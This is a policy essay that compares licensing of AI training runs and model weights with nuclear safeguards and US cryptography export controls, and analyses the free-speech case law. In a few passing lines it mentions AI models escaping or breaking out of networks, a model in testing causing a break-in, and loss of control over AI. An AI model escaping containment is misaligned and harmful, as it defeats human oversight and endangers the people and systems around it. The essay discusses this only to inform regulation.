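Before June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and did so again in the war that began in February 2026. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety in June 2025. Iran later let some of them return, but only to sites that had not been attacked, and by the autumn of 2026 they could visit only the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by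 November the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that month that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The IAEA's director had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding those sites. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the uranium, which would fit in a lorry and could be stored elsewhere.

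The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, but China and Russia will probably veto new sanctions (Indian Defense News, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites*, 2026). The bombing may also make other governments more reluctant to declare what they have, since a list of sites could help an enemy choose targets. A government with a large AI data centre might be reluctant to declare it for the same reason.

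### How far chips resemble uranium

Chips are easier than uranium to control at the source. Iraq bought uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted more from its own phosphate ore, whereas nearly all advanced AI chips pass through a few companies. Inspectors can also count chips, so they would avoid the measurement errors that occur at a plutonium plant. Harack and colleagues argue that hardware is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

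But inspectors would learn less from counting chips than they do from weighing plutonium. A state that makes a bomb from declared material has to remove the material, which leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas a firm can train a forbidden model without removing any chips. Inspectors would have to account for the computation as well, and engineers are still working on ways to do that. Harack and colleagues think that AI agreements resembling older ones, such as those on sharing civilian nuclear technology, would be about as easy to verify, but that rules on what computers may compute pose a new and harder problem.

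The amount of computation that matters in AI is also much less stable than the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb, which has changed little since 1945. If the plutonium requirement had fallen threefold a year, as the computation needed for a given level of AI ability may be doing, the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold would have shrunk to about 100 grams within four years, and inspectors would have had little hope of tracking such small amounts.

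Nuclear work contaminates the rooms where it happens, so inspectors could detect an experiment from two specks of dust 15 years later. A training run draws a great deal of power while it lasts but leaves no such residue, and it produces a file that somebody can copy and hide on a few disks. In November 1991 inspectors could watch Iraq's unused bomb-grade reactor fuel leave the country and know that it was gone. Nobody could be as sure that a company had deleted every copy of a model.

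Safeguards are agreements with governments, but most leading AI developers are private companies, so reactor licensing is the closer model. The NRC can inspect a company's plant, fine the company or shut the plant down without asking the Security Council. But a reactor stays in one place and does the same job for 40 years or more, while a data centre can train several different models in one year.

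An AI treaty would also have to cover the countries subject to the lightest nuclear safeguards. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, which are two of the five recognised nuclear-armed states. Both accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have offered, and neither has ever had to give foreign inspectors a full account of its nuclear material.

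## Cryptography and the constitutional limits on licensing research

A better way to train an AI model may fit on a few pages of code, which makes it harder for inspectors to track than nuclear fuel rods. The longest American attempt to control research of this kind concerned cryptography and ran from the late 1970s to 2000. The lawsuits it provoked are the closest thing to precedents on whether the government could license AI research.

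### Pressure on the universities

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, secretly did most of the serious American work on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical system built on the same idea.

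The government classed cryptography as a munition, so sending equipment or technical data abroad without a licence could be a crime. In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing privately, warned an engineers' society that its members might break this law by presenting papers at a conference open to foreigners. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper for several months. Hellman still went to the conference and was not prosecuted. On legal advice, he presented his students' work himself, because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student.

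In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after his university protested. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the existing export rules were unconstitutional if they made scientists get licences for their ideas about cryptography.

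The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group made up mostly of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse. Many took part, probably because the agency asked for so few changes. The arrangement broke down in 1989, when the agency asked Xerox not to publish Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

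Secrecy inside a government worked better but gained little time. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the essentials of both the Stanford and the MIT methods by 1974. They kept the work secret, but the academics found the same methods independently within four years.

### Export licences for software

From 1992 American companies could export popular software fairly easily if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Somebody trying every 40-bit key faces

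2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student broke such a key in eight days with spare time on other people's computers. The government later allowed 56 bits, which gives 65,536 times as many keys, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. The key limit went out of date as computing got cheaper, as a fixed compute threshold would.

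People also found ways around the rules. Philip Zimmermann's PGP, a free program with strong encryption, appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Because the rules covered code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book, his supporters exported PGP on paper and volunteers in Europe scanned it back in. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

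In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people export publicly available encryption code without a licence, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Authors only had to send the government a copy of the code or its web address. The change replaced prior approval with declaration, and in 2021 the department dropped the notice requirement for most such code.

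The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. Many companies also sold the weak export version in the United States to avoid maintaining two products, so ordinary Americans had worse security for years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys. The NSA may have gained valuable intelligence during the delay, but it has never published enough for outsiders to judge.

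The controls did not stop scientists from publishing the central ideas or foreigners from using them. A government trying to control AI research would have one advantage the NSA lacked. Encryption runs on any personal computer, but many new training methods matter most on a large cluster, which officials can regulate separately.

### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops people from saying something, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because a censor can suppress criticism before anyone hears it.

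In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only by showing that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Courts have used his phrase as a test ever since.

Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publication, which has to pass that test, from a licensing scheme, which courts may accept if it has enough safeguards. The Supreme Court set out the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the film should not be shown.

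#### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this information "born secret". In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews.

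In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March. He then tried to persuade the magazine to withhold the secret material voluntarily, and granted a longer injunction when that failed, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Mark and Scher write that he reasoned that some information is destructive enough to endanger life, and with it the right to speak.

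The ban lasted about six months. In September another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government abandoned the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran the article in November.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, argues that District Judge Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. The precedent is weak because a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts and no higher court reviewed this one. But no court has struck down the "born secret" rule.

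#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up less than four printed pages. The export rules controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, so he designed Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption program. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department said he needed a licence for the code, his plain-English instructions and even his academic paper. The department dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

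In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is expression when cryptographers use it to share ideas. The government had argued that the First Amendment does not cover code because code can control a machine, but the majority held that expression does not lose its protection because it also has a useful function.

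The majority then held the licensing system unconstitutional because of its procedures. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered almost no limit. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid that deadline by referring the application to the President. Rejected applicants could not go to court. The majority stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought that exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who want the code want to use it rather than discuss it.

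The Ninth Circuit's decision for Bernstein, the most famous ruling that code is speech, is not binding on any court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then relaxed its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back without a new decision. In 2003 the district judge ruled against Bernstein because he no longer had standing to sue.

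#### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy that contained the code.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a court should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government must show that the harms are real and that the rule will actually reduce them. The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. It sent the case back to the district court to consider the amended export rules, without striking them down. Unlike *Bernstein*, this opinion still stands and binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

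### What a court might make of an AI licence

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so how courts would rule on AI licensing is uncertain. The ruling would probably also depend on what the government tries to license.

#### A training run

Running chips in a data centre looks like conduct. A court that agreed would apply the lenient test for ordinary business rules, which requires only that the rule be a rational way to serve a legitimate purpose. If the court thought the licence also burdened speech, it would probably use intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to be substantially related to an important public interest.

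If a firm sued after being refused a licence for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the government would compare the licence to a building permit. A city may require even a newspaper to get a permit for a printing plant, because the permit gives officials little chance to censor the news. The licence likewise depends on the size of the run and the security of the site, not on what the model will write about. The government could also cite the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as proof that a model in testing can do real harm, which is the kind of evidence the Sixth Circuit asked for.

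The firm would answer that the government has singled out the machines that produce language. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink, which are also physical goods, because it fell on the press alone. The firm could add that a containment rule would deal with escapes without stopping the run.

The government probably has the better argument if its conditions concern physical security, network security and monitoring, but its case is weaker if officials refuse a training run because of what they expect the finished model to tell people.

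#### Released weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They argue that engineers discuss training algorithms with one another, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes, and they read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. That reading is mistaken, because the judges said in a footnote that they expressed no view on whether object code is protected.

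A developer could argue that it publishes weights so that other scientists can study them, and that a language model's whole function is to produce text. The Supreme Court has also protected people's right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher counter with rulings that upheld limits on computer files for making guns. Those courts disagreed about whether the files were speech, but accepted that the government could regulate what the files do.

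The standard of judicial review might depend on what the safety test measures. If officials check whether a model can break out of a network, a court may treat the requirement as a neutral rule about behaviour and apply intermediate scrutiny. If they check whether the model will explain how to make a virus, they are judging the content of text. The government would then face strict scrutiny and have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

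Some laws survive even strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, including by teaching them to settle disputes peacefully, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher infer that a court could accept preventing a future danger as a compelling interest, and would do so more readily for biological weapons than for a loss of control over AI. But that ban covered work done with particular groups and left people free to speak independently, and publishing model weights for everyone is closer to independent speech.

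A licensing requirement that passed these tests could still be struck down over its procedures. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system need not have all the *Freedman* safeguards, but it still expected clear standards and access to a court. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, sets deadlines, though they add up to about nine months. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 looks more vulnerable because it required licences without giving reasons or a deadline for a decision. Congress still exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on suing agencies, one of the defects the Ninth Circuit found in 1999.

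#### A published method

Scientific papers and lectures are speech. If the government classified AI methods and then went to court to stop a researcher from publishing one, it would have to meet Stewart's test, which would be very hard for most algorithmic research. A method that halves the cost of training harms nobody until someone obtains the chips, trains a model and misuses it, so the damage is neither direct nor immediate. Warren's ruling would help the government only if a judge accepted that the method was as dangerous as the design of a hydrogen bomb.

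Punishing the author after publication would avoid a prior restraint, but prosecutors seldom bring such cases, partly because a public trial can reveal more of the secret. Communicating nuclear secrets is a crime under the Atomic Energy Act only if the person intended to injure the United States or help another country, or had reason to expect that result. A researcher who posts a paper to impress colleagues might not meet either condition.

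The government has more power over people who agree to its terms. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, even though his book contained no classified information. Officials could ask for similar promises from researchers who want a security clearance or access to a government cluster. They could also forbid companies to use a dangerous method in large training runs, which would regulate conduct rather than speech. Neither power would stop an independent researcher from publishing an idea. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban teaching and publishing some research, so it would probably need a change in constitutional law.

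#### A duty to declare

Requiring a declaration compels a company to speak rather than restricting its speech, but the First Amendment limits both. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts. Mark and Scher cite a federal appeals court decision that upheld a registration requirement for people selling software that gave trading advice. Requiring a firm to declare its planned computation, its chips and the address of its data centre should be about as safe constitutionally.

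Questions that call for opinions are riskier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required online companies to report on how their services might harm children. It also ruled against a law that required social media companies to explain how they defined terms such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could use both decisions to challenge a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk. A requirement to submit a confidential safety case about its own networks would be easier to defend, because the safety case would deal mostly with engineering.

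### A regulator with vague powers

A licensing requirement could also fail in court if Congress had not clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. Licensing an industry in which American companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year is almost certainly such a question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

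No existing agency has that authority, according to Mark and Scher. Smith suggests that the Commerce Department could run licensing because it has experience with export controls, or the Energy Department because it runs supercomputers and guards nuclear secrets. Either would need a new statute. The Defense Production Act, the basis of President Biden's reporting duty, has no provision for forbidding a company to train or release a model. A president could therefore probably revive the reports with less legal risk than creating a licence.

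Even with a good statute, the regulator could struggle to keep its rules up to date. The White House may take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final text. Together, these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. By then, better algorithms could have left the rule's compute threshold badly out of date.

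Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but judges interpret the exception narrowly. One court allowed it for a 2003 rule on pilots who might be security risks. Another struck down the COVID-19 mask rule for travellers, partly because health officials had skipped comment. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these procedures.

That would make the regulator faster, but it could make the licence harder to defend in a free speech case. The *Bernstein* panel objected to officials having too much discretion and too few deadlines. The safest law would probably set out the grounds for refusal and let the regulator adjust only technical details, such as the compute threshold. It would also give a refused company a prompt hearing and a written reason. A law that let officials refuse any run they considered contrary to the public interest would be open to both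 kinds of challenge.

### Europe

European courts have no equally strong presumption against prior restraint. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government restrict expression if the restriction is set out in law and necessary for an aim such as public safety. Judges look closely at bans on publication, but mostly ask whether they are proportionate. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business, and allows proportionate limits on both.

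A Dutch dispute shows how a licensing requirement for research might fare in court. Ron Fouchier of Rotterdam led one of the two teams behind the ferret experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The Dutch government said he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one. In 2013 a court upheld the requirement, and in 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling without settling whether the government had been right to require a licence.

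The bigger obstacle for the EU may be its limited power to act. It based the AI Act mainly on its authority over the single market, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Licensing models that companies sell in Europe would fit the EU's market authority fairly well, but national governments might have to license secret research that never reaches the market.
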